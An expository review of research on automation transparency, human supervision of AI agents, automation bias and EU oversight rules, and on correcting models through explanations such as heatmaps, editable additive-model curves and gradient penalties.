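*Automation transparency* is how far an interface shows an operator what an automated system is doing, why, and what it expects next. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army report, divided this information into three levels. They based the levels on Endsley's theory of *situation awareness*, which is a person's knowledge of a changing situation. In that theory, a pilot first perceives three enemy aircraft, then understands what their position says about their purpose, and then projects what they will do next. The transparency model lists what a display should show about a machine to support each step:

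1. The machine's current state, goals and proposed actions.
2. The reasons for those actions, including the constraints that the machine took into account.
3. The outcomes it predicts, their likelihood and any uncertainty about them.

A supply robot's display might show at the first level that the robot is turning left, at the second that a wall blocks the direct route, and at the third that it will arrive four minutes late, give or take two. Only the second level is an explanation in the usual sense, but the third may be more useful to an operator deciding whether to step in. Chen and colleagues do not think every display needs all three levels. When time is short, the proposed action and its predicted outcome may be enough.

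They wanted transparency to calibrate trust rather than simply raise it, and they expected operators to have more work because they would have more to read. They also pointed out a mistake that accept-or-reject experiments can miss, in which the operator rightly overrides the machine but then makes the wrong correction.

### Choosing plans for unmanned vehicles

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) is the best-known test of the model. Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a planning agent recommended one plan and offered a backup, and the participant chose between them. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The first showed only the plans. The second added the agent's reasons, such as the speed and coverage of each vehicle, in a text box and a chart. The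 third also showed uncertainties, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

The recommended plan was wrong in three of the eight missions, because it did not fit outside information such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. Bhaskara gives the acceptance and rejection rates from which this table is calculated:

| Display | Right plans accepted | Wrong plans rejected | Good choices in eight missions |
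|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 5.5 |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 6.4 |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 6.9 |

Someone who accepted every recommendation would have made five good choices. With the plans alone, participants did only slightly better. The reasons helped them accept right plans and reject wrong ones, while the uncertainty information mainly helped them reject wrong ones. They accepted 45 per cent of the agent's wrong plans with the first display and 19 per cent with the third.

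The extra information increased neither workload nor response time, contrary to what Chen and colleagues had expected. But the conditions were favourable. The operators received information that the agent's plan had not taken into account, so a list of the agent's reasons could show them what was missing. The displayed information was also always accurate, whereas post-hoc explanations may not be. Finally, the agent was wrong three times in eight, which gave the operators good reason to check its plans.

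### When more information stops helping

In another experiment that Bhaskara reviews, Wright and colleagues had people guide a convoy through a simulated city while also answering messages and looking out for threats. An agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw the reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third saw both, plus how old the fog report was.

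People who saw the reason accepted the fewest wrong recommendations. Adding the age of the report removed most of the benefit, perhaps because people were then unsure how to interpret the reason. The display that prevented the most errors was rated lowest for trust and perceived usability, much as people had liked the most effective cognitive-forcing designs least.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants watched for threats while keeping track of a robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. The simulation paused from time to time so that they could answer questions about the robot. When the display included predicted outcomes as well as plans and reasons, participants understood the robot's reasons better and were better at predicting what would happen to it. Adding information about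 uncertainty did not improve their answers. None of the displays changed their workload.

Uncertainty information may have helped more in Mercado's experiment because participants had to decide whether to reject a plan, while the robot experiment tested only whether people understood what the robot was doing. The robot experiment was also the only one of the five studies in Bhaskara's review that measured situation awareness, so the other four do not show whether better decisions came from a better mental model.

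Larger reviews disagree about whether transparency helps on average. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, found a promising effect on situation awareness and performance, without extra workload, when people supervised agents or responded to their proposals. But results varied with the task and the display. In a meta-analysis of ten studies, Rajabiyazdi could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average, though ten studies are too few to rule out a benefit.

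Later experiments with unmanned vehicles suggest when transparency helps. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, a more transparent display made people faster and more accurate, and they found the work easier. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, people had either 25 or 12 seconds to judge each piece of advice. Transparency improved accuracy but did not make up for the harm done by the shorter limit. *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) reports that transparency improved decisions only among people with good control of their attention.

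Transparency can also lead people to check less. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023) found that people with a more transparent display verified the automation's advice less often and decided faster, but no more accurately. The paper describes this as a benefit, which it is if people use the saved time for other tasks. But in the same experiment, people on high-risk missions checked more and also rejected more wrong advice. If a display reassures people enough that they skip those checks, it could do harm when the automation fails.

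Most of this evidence concerns faulty proposals that the system makes when the operator already has a decision to make. Much less of it concerns failures that occur without alerting the operator. The 2018 paper on situation awareness reports that people supervising RoboLeader became complacent when it worked with a high level of autonomy, which is when a failure without an alert would be most dangerous.

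### Explaining agents trained by reinforcement

An agent trained by reinforcement learning doesn't record reasons for its actions that an interface could display, so researchers have to extract explanations that people can understand. In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) tested two ways of doing this with 124 people who watched an agent play a simple strategy game.

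One group saw heatmaps of the parts of the game that most affected the agent's choice, another saw *reward bars*, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Reward bars divide the total reward the agent predicts for each action into types. Suppose it predicts that attacking a large fort would earn 80 points for damage to the enemy and lose 50 for damage to itself, while attacking a small one would earn 40 and lose 5. The agent attacks the small fort because the total is 35 points instead of 30, and the bars show that it does so to avoid damage. A heatmap might highlight both forts without showing this.

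Only the people who saw both explanations described the agent's behaviour significantly better than those who saw neither. But they also had to make disproportionate mental effort, and in some situations they predicted the agent's next action worse than every other group. A better general understanding of an agent therefore does not guarantee better predictions at a particular moment, and an operator watching several agents may be unable to make the extra effort.

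### Delegating to language-model agents

People who use language-model agents often hand over a task before seeing any output. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied this decision in *AI, Take the Wheel*, along with the more familiar decision of whether to accept a visible answer. Twenty-three experienced quiz players formed nine teams and played 24 matches with 16 AI agents. The agents were 30 to 80 per cent accurate and used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are well behind the best models of late 2026. Before each round, every team picked two agents, knowing them only by nickname.

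In the first type of question, a moderator read out clues that became progressively easier, and any player or agent could interrupt with an answer. If the answer was wrong, the team lost five points and none of its members could answer that question again. The players could not check an agent's answer before it interrupted, but they could mute the agent for the rest of the game. One question began by describing a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, and an agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 per cent confidence when the right answer was Christ. The team immediately asked to mute the agent.

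Gor and colleagues estimated what would have happened if the teams had muted their agents at other times. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, and they captured 79 per cent of the gain available to someone who knew every agent's answers in advance. But they chose the best moment in only 9 per cent of cases. They muted too late in 73 per cent, when the agent might already have lost them points, and too early in the other 18 per cent, by an average of 9.8 questions in a round of 20.

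So the teams usually left a weak agent running too long, and sometimes gave up on a useful one after a few early errors. The rules made the second mistake worse, because a team could not switch a muted agent back on. The researchers recommend letting users switch an agent off for particular topics instead. Their estimates are uncertain, since nobody can know whether a player would have answered a question correctly if an agent had not interrupted.

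For the second type of question, the team first agreed on its own answer. It then saw its two agents' answers, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer.

| Answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Team's first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the two agents, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better agent on each question | 77.6% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

This is a strong example of complementary performance, because the teams beat even a perfect choice between their two agents. At least one of the three first answers was right on 81.2 per cent of the questions, so the teams must sometimes have found an answer that neither they nor the agents had given. However, the teams' first answers did not count towards the score, and the players had more time to think before their final ones. So some of the improvement might have happened without AI, and the experiment had no group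 that answered twice without it to test this.

Teams that could have corrected themselves by adopting an agent's right answer failed to do so 3.9 per cent of the time. Teams that were already right switched to a wrong answer 1.7 per cent of the time, but that figure appears to include questions the agents also got right, where they could not have misled anyone. When both agents gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a right answer more than 10 per cent of the time.

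Agreement influenced the players even more when it supported their own mistake. When one agent repeated the team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other agent's right answer 64.5 per cent of the time. A second opinion from a similar source is less useful than it seems, and agents built on the same language model may well share its mistakes.

One of the researchers watched recordings of the matches and noted why teams changed their answers. Agreement between the agents accounted for 54.8 per cent of the changes and the players' own knowledge for 35.0 per cent. Explanations accounted for only 4.4 per cent and confidence scores for 2.2 per cent. Teams that relied on the confidence scores were right about half the time, partly because scores from different agents are not comparable. When asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine, one agent answered carbon with 93 per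 cent confidence, while the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87 per cent.

Explanations seem to have helped when they cited specific clues from the question, which players could check. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12 per cent more often when they saw such explanations. But this is a correlation, and better agents may also write better explanations. Players tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or used wording similar to the question's, but coherent reasoning was a better sign that an answer was right.

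When their agents disagreed, the teams learned to pick the right one, going from 27.1 per cent of the time at first to 75.0 per cent by the end. Unlike participants in most experiments on advice, they could watch the agents succeed and fail over several rounds, and the competition gave them a reason to care. Supervisors at work may not see results as quickly or have a competition to motivate them.

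### Automation bias and the duty to oversee

*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour a system's recommendation over one's own judgement, even when better information contradicts the system. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experiments on it, with 19,774 participants. They conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable but often fail to improve decisions or reduce the bias. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can even strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI.

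They recommend designs that make people verify the output for themselves. An earlier review that they cite found that the harder automation is to verify, the more likely people are to trust it too much, which agrees with the maze experiments. Accurate automation makes the problem worse, because every success gives people less reason to check.

Romeo and Conti selected studies of automation bias or over-reliance, so their review cannot show whether people follow wrong advice more often than they reject right advice. Gor and colleagues found that experts who had seen the agents fail rejected right advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The same person could make both errors on one shift, by leaving a faulty drone alone for too long and then refusing to use it again after the repair.

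Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Under amendments described in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), these requirements now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

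Romeo and Conti cite legal scholars who argue that the Act does not deal adequately with automation bias in decisions that people and AI make together. Telling overseers about the bias will probably not be enough. In one of the vehicle experiments, *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, the interface prompted people whose trust was inappropriate to take their time and check the display carefully, but their decisions did not become more accurate.

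## Correcting a model through its explanations

A user who rejects a wrong answer avoids that mistake, but a faulty model will keep making it until someone repairs the model. That person has to notice the fault, locate it, and change the model without causing new errors. Correcting a concept score in a bottleneck model changes only one answer, whereas the repairs in this section also change every later answer.

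### Noticing a fault nobody mentioned

A model's faults are hardest to notice when its accuracy stays high. A *spurious signal* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection with it. For example, one network for detecting hip fractures relied on the type of scanner that took the X-ray. Such a network can do well on new X-rays from the same hospital but fail on those from another.

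Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted faults in image classifiers and asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells them. The testers saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and heatmaps. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings for three kinds of heatmap.

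| Model | Plain gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on a spurious signal | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Learned from wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

People firmly rejected the model with wrong labels, but mainly because they could see that it named the wrong breeds. For the model with the spurious signal, most said that the heatmap did not highlight the part of the image they expected. Some still recommended the model despite this evidence of the fault. Everyone saw heatmaps, so the study doesn't show how people would have judged the models from predictions alone.

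A larger study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), added that comparison. It recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, and warned only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. Participants saw predictions alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: heatmaps, the training images that had most influenced the prediction, or scores from TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a prediction depends on a user-defined concept, such as stripes.

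| Participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, each kind of explanation lowered the median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, so people had some doubt about the model but did not reject it. Those who saw influential training images also gave the sound model a 3, so their ratings did not distinguish the two models. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the faulty model. That combination makes sense because TCAV can test only the concepts that someone has thought to supply.

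Tests without participants help explain these results. The researchers trained networks to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. A heatmap can highlight a tag only if the image contains one, so someone who inspects only images without the tag may see nothing wrong. The heatmaps also tended to highlight the tag when the network did not rely on it, which could lead a developer to repair a sound model. None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

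*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful. It proposes a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation reveal unknown spurious signals, and concludes that some may be effective. Even if an explanation contains the necessary information, a person still has to recognize it as a sign of trouble. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) also cautions that results from current tests may not carry over to real debugging, where faults aren't planted deliberately.

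### Locating the fault

Heatmaps become more useful once a developer suspects that a model relies on a particular signal. Adebayo and colleagues advise choosing an image that contains the signal and computing the heatmap for the class the signal seems to indicate. If a developer suspects that a hospital tag makes the network classify hand X-rays as those of young children, a heatmap for an untagged adult hand is of little use.

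A developer can also test the suspicion without an explanation. To check the faults they had planted, the researchers added the signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often it switched to the linked class. They called a network faulty if it switched more than 85 per cent of the time, and sound if it switched less than 10 per cent of the time for every signal. This test measures how the tag affects predictions, and false alarms in a heatmap can't affect the result. An explanation is most useful before the test, if it gives the developer the idea of testing the tag.

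### Editing a curve

In an additive model, a suspicious curve shows where something may be wrong. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program that lets people repair such curves without writing code. The user selects part of a curve and can drag it up or down, flatten it, join its ends with a straight line or set its contribution to zero. Another tool makes the selected part rise or fall steadily while changing it as little as possible.

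After each edit, the program recalculates the model's accuracy for all cases, for those in the selected range, or for a group such as women. It saves the edit with the time and a note giving the reason. The user can return to any earlier version, and must review and confirm every edit before saving the final model.

Wang and colleagues used the program on the pneumonia model with the misleading asthma curve. They set the contribution of asthma to zero, which gives asthmatics an average risk, other things being equal. They also found that predicted risk dropped sharply after the age of 100. The data included few patients that old, and the physician on the team worried that the drop would deprive them of care. The team therefore raised their predicted risk to that of slightly younger patients.

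The second edit shows why the program reports accuracy for the people an edit affects. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.04 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 patients. But the edit affected just 28 of them, and the model now wrongly predicted death for two more of those 28, or 7 per cent. Women were overrepresented among the 28 because they tend to live longer.

An edit that lowers accuracy is not necessarily a mistake, because a misleading pattern can improve a model's accuracy on the data, as it did with asthma. Whether to make an edit also depends on which errors matter more. In a model for deciding which children need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, another physician removed a dip in predicted risk at temperatures of 103 to 104°F. He thought the dip might reflect delayed treatment, and he preferred some false alarms to missing a sick child.

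Seven data scientists who tried the program on a loan model enjoyed using it, but disagreed about what to edit. The model gave applicants with almost no debt a lower chance of repaying than those with a little more. Five of the seven thought this pattern made sense, because people with almost no debt may have little experience of borrowing. Two of the five raised these applicants' predicted chance anyway, one because he did not want to punish people for having no debt. One participant warned that anybody could use the program to add whatever relationship they liked. The hour-long sessions showed that people could use the program, but did not test whether the edited models led to better decisions.

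### How an edit can move the error

Correlated features can leave a repair incomplete. Suppose the hospital also recorded inhaler prescriptions, which nearly all asthmatics have. Training might split the misleading effect between the two features, with each contributing −0.3 to the log-odds of death. Together they make an asthmatic's odds of dying look 45 per cent lower. Setting the asthma contribution to zero leaves the inhaler's −0.3, which still makes the odds look 26 per cent lower.

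Deleting the asthma column and retraining could be worse, because the inhaler curve could take over nearly the whole effect and asthmatics would again appear to have 45 per cent lower odds. The model would be about as dangerous as before, and nobody could find the problem by looking for a curve labelled "asthma". A term for a pair of features, such as asthma and age, can preserve part of the effect in the same way.

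An edit can also introduce an error. Suppose that, for a fever, a model's morning temperature curve adds 1.4 to the risk score and its evening curve subtracts 0.4. The total of 1.0 is about right for patients who have a fever all day. If a developer sets the evening curve to zero because a fever should not lower the risk, the total rises to 1.4 and the model overstates these patients' risk.

Wang and colleagues partly guard against this with a panel that compares the patients affected by an edit with all the others and ranks the features by how much they differ. If a developer selected the patients with asthma, inhaler prescriptions would appear near the top, and the developer could inspect the curve for that feature too. They did not test whether errors moved to correlated features after an edit.

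### Penalizing the wrong reasons

An image network has no curves to redraw, so a developer has to retrain it. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, let a person mark the parts of each input that should not matter, and then penalized the network for being sensitive to them. Training minimizes

L = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log(ŷₙₖ) + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d [Aₙ_d × ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log(ŷₙₖ)]² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

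Here n numbers the training cases, k the classes, and d the parts of the input, such as pixels.

- The first term is the prediction error. The label yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the network gives to that class. The term is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability.
- The second term penalizes wrong reasons. Aₙ_d is 1 if a person has marked that part of the input as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The expression after it is the *input gradient*, which measures how much a tiny change to that part would change the log probabilities, added up over the classes.
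- The third term keeps the network's weights, θ, small, which is a standard way to discourage overfitting.

The factors λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties. Suppose the gradient is 3 at a pixel in a marked corner and 2 at a pixel in the middle. With λ₁ = 0.1, the corner pixel adds 0.1 × 3² = 0.9 to the loss, and the middle pixel adds nothing. If training reduces the corner gradient to 0.5, the penalty falls to 0.025. The network can still use the corner if that greatly improves its predictions. This is deliberate, because people may mark the wrong pixels.

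Developers normally choose such factors by testing accuracy on held-out data. That can fail here, because a network that uses a spurious signal will also score well on held-out images with the same signal. Ross and colleagues instead recommend making the first two terms roughly equal in size. If λ₁ is far too high, the network doesn't learn from the labels and does no better than guessing.

They tested the method on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network classified 99.6 per cent of the training images correctly, but only 55 per cent of the test images. When trained with the squares marked as irrelevant, it did about as well on the test images as the same kind of network trained on normal digits, which scored 96 per cent.

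The researchers also tried a version for cases where nobody knows which features to mark. It trains one network, marks the features that network was most sensitive to, and trains another that has to rely on different ones. An expert then chooses among the networks. On the digits, the second network already recovered normal accuracy. This use of the Rashomon effect also makes flawed reasons easier to notice, because the expert can compare several sets of reasons instead of judging one alone.

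Because the penalty uses gradients, it has two limits. A gradient describes the effect of only tiny changes, so a small gradient in a marked region does not prove that a larger change there would have no effect. Marking individual pixels can also show which parts of an image the network should not use, but it cannot easily specify that the network may use a background's shape and not its blur.

### Correcting a plant classifier

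In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) turned this into a repeated exchange between a person and a model. The program picks a case and shows the model's prediction with an explanation. The person corrects the label if it is wrong, or marks any part of the explanation that should not matter. The model learns from the correction before the program picks another case.

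The main test used images of discs cut from sugar beet leaves, some healthy and some infected with a fungus. A hyperspectral camera, which records many more wavelengths than an ordinary one, took the images. The network classified 99 per cent correctly, which seemed too high for such a difficult task. Heatmaps showed that it recognized infected samples by the agar, the nutrient gel under the leaf, even when the leaf had visible spots. The agar reflected light differently under infected leaves.

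A plant physiologist judged that the network should never base a prediction on the background. The researchers then marked everything except the leaf as irrelevant and retrained the network with a version of Ross and colleagues' penalty, applied to Grad-CAM heatmaps. They therefore simulated the scientist's corrections from a single expert judgement, and did not test how many corrections a scientist would need to make or how often those corrections would be mistaken.

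The researchers had no test images without the misleading agar, so they made some by replacing the background with average values. The table gives *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy on healthy leaves and the accuracy on infected leaves, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

| Hyperspectral test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99% | 95% |
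| Background replaced by the average of non-leaf areas | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced by the average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

On the original images, the correction appears to lower performance by 4 percentage points. When the researchers replaced the background so that neither network could use the agar as a clue, the corrected network did 6 to 32 points better than the original one. The gain depends heavily on how they replaced the background, and neither replacement is the same as a leaf photographed in a field.

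The method worked less well on ordinary colour photographs of the same leaves. Accuracy fell from 89 to 87 per cent, and the network still used the background to some extent. Healthy and infected tissue differ mainly at wavelengths that an ordinary camera doesn't record, so the photographs contained less relevant information for the network to use instead. This kind of correction depends on the data containing relevant features that can replace the irrelevant ones.

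### Whether training for explanations raises accuracy

DARPA's managers reported that explainability can improve performance, and suggested that training a system to explain itself gives it extra supervision. The digit and leaf experiments support this for cases where conditions change between training and use. There is also some evidence that explanations let a model learn from fewer examples. Ross and colleagues used a toy task in which small coloured images belonged to one class if their four corners matched. When they marked everything except the corners as irrelevant, a network reached 95 per cent accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without the marks.

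Extra supervision can take other forms too. Ross and colleagues cite work from 2007 onwards that trained classifiers on both labels and *rationales*, the annotators' reasons for those labels. In Koh and colleagues' bird experiment, adding concept labels made an ordinary network slightly more accurate, but requiring the network to base its decisions on the concepts made it less accurate.

Other results suggest that correcting a model does not always make it more accurate. Schramowski and colleagues also corrected a network that recognized horses by a source tag in the corner of the photograph. It stopped using the tag, but its test accuracy over five classes fell from 78 to 73 per cent. This may be because the tag had also helped it classify the test photographs, or the penalty may have suppressed useful features as well. In the toy task, marking the corners as irrelevant made the network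 less accurate until it had many examples, because it had to learn a harder rule. A person who marks the wrong features on a real task could reduce accuracy in a similar way.

The clearest gains also come from tests designed to produce them. The researchers planted the grey squares and knew where they were, and the leaf experiment used a background that was always irrelevant. Much of the benefit may come from training the network to ignore specified features, whichever technique is used. On images of clothing with misleading corner patches, Schramowski and colleagues raised test accuracy from 48 to 85 per cent by adding three copies of each training image with the patches randomized. The gradient penalty achieved the same accuracy. The distinctive contribution of explanations is to show what needs randomizing, as the heatmaps of the agar did.

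DARPA's managers were therefore right that training with explanations can raise performance, but these experiments support a narrower claim than the managers' wording suggests. The gain is likely when the training data contain a misleading shortcut, someone identifies it correctly, and the shortcut is absent when people use the model. If the shortcut is still present then, training the model to ignore it usually lowers accuracy somewhat, although a scientist studying leaf disease would still want that.

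### Driving models that take advice

A system that accepts advice lets its user influence it without marking pixels or retraining it. *Grounding Human-to-Vehicle Advice for Self-driving Vehicles* (2019) describes a driving model that links sentences such as "pedestrians are in crosswalk" to the car's visual input, then predicts a steering angle and a speed. The researchers distinguish advice from commands because a passenger who is not watching the road closely could give a dangerous order. They also train the model to learn from past advice, so that it attends to important objects without new advice.

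DARPA's managers singled out a result from the University of California, Berkeley, that a self-driving car's ability to take advice raised users' trust beyond what explanations achieved. They called it intriguing and expected users to prefer systems they can correct quickly. But they reported only that trust rose. To show that the added trust was appropriate, an experiment would have to find that people relied on the car more when it drove well and took over when it was about to make a mistake.

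Trust could rise simply because people like having some control. Wang and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, which found that people will use imperfect algorithms if they can modify them even slightly. A passenger whose advice makes the car slow down at one crossing may reasonably trust it more at crossings, but has learned nothing about how it handles ice. An experiment could test whether the trust comes from safer driving or from being heard. Some passengers would get a car that acts on their advice, and others would get a car that only acknowledges it. If both groups trusted the car equally, the trust would come from being heard.
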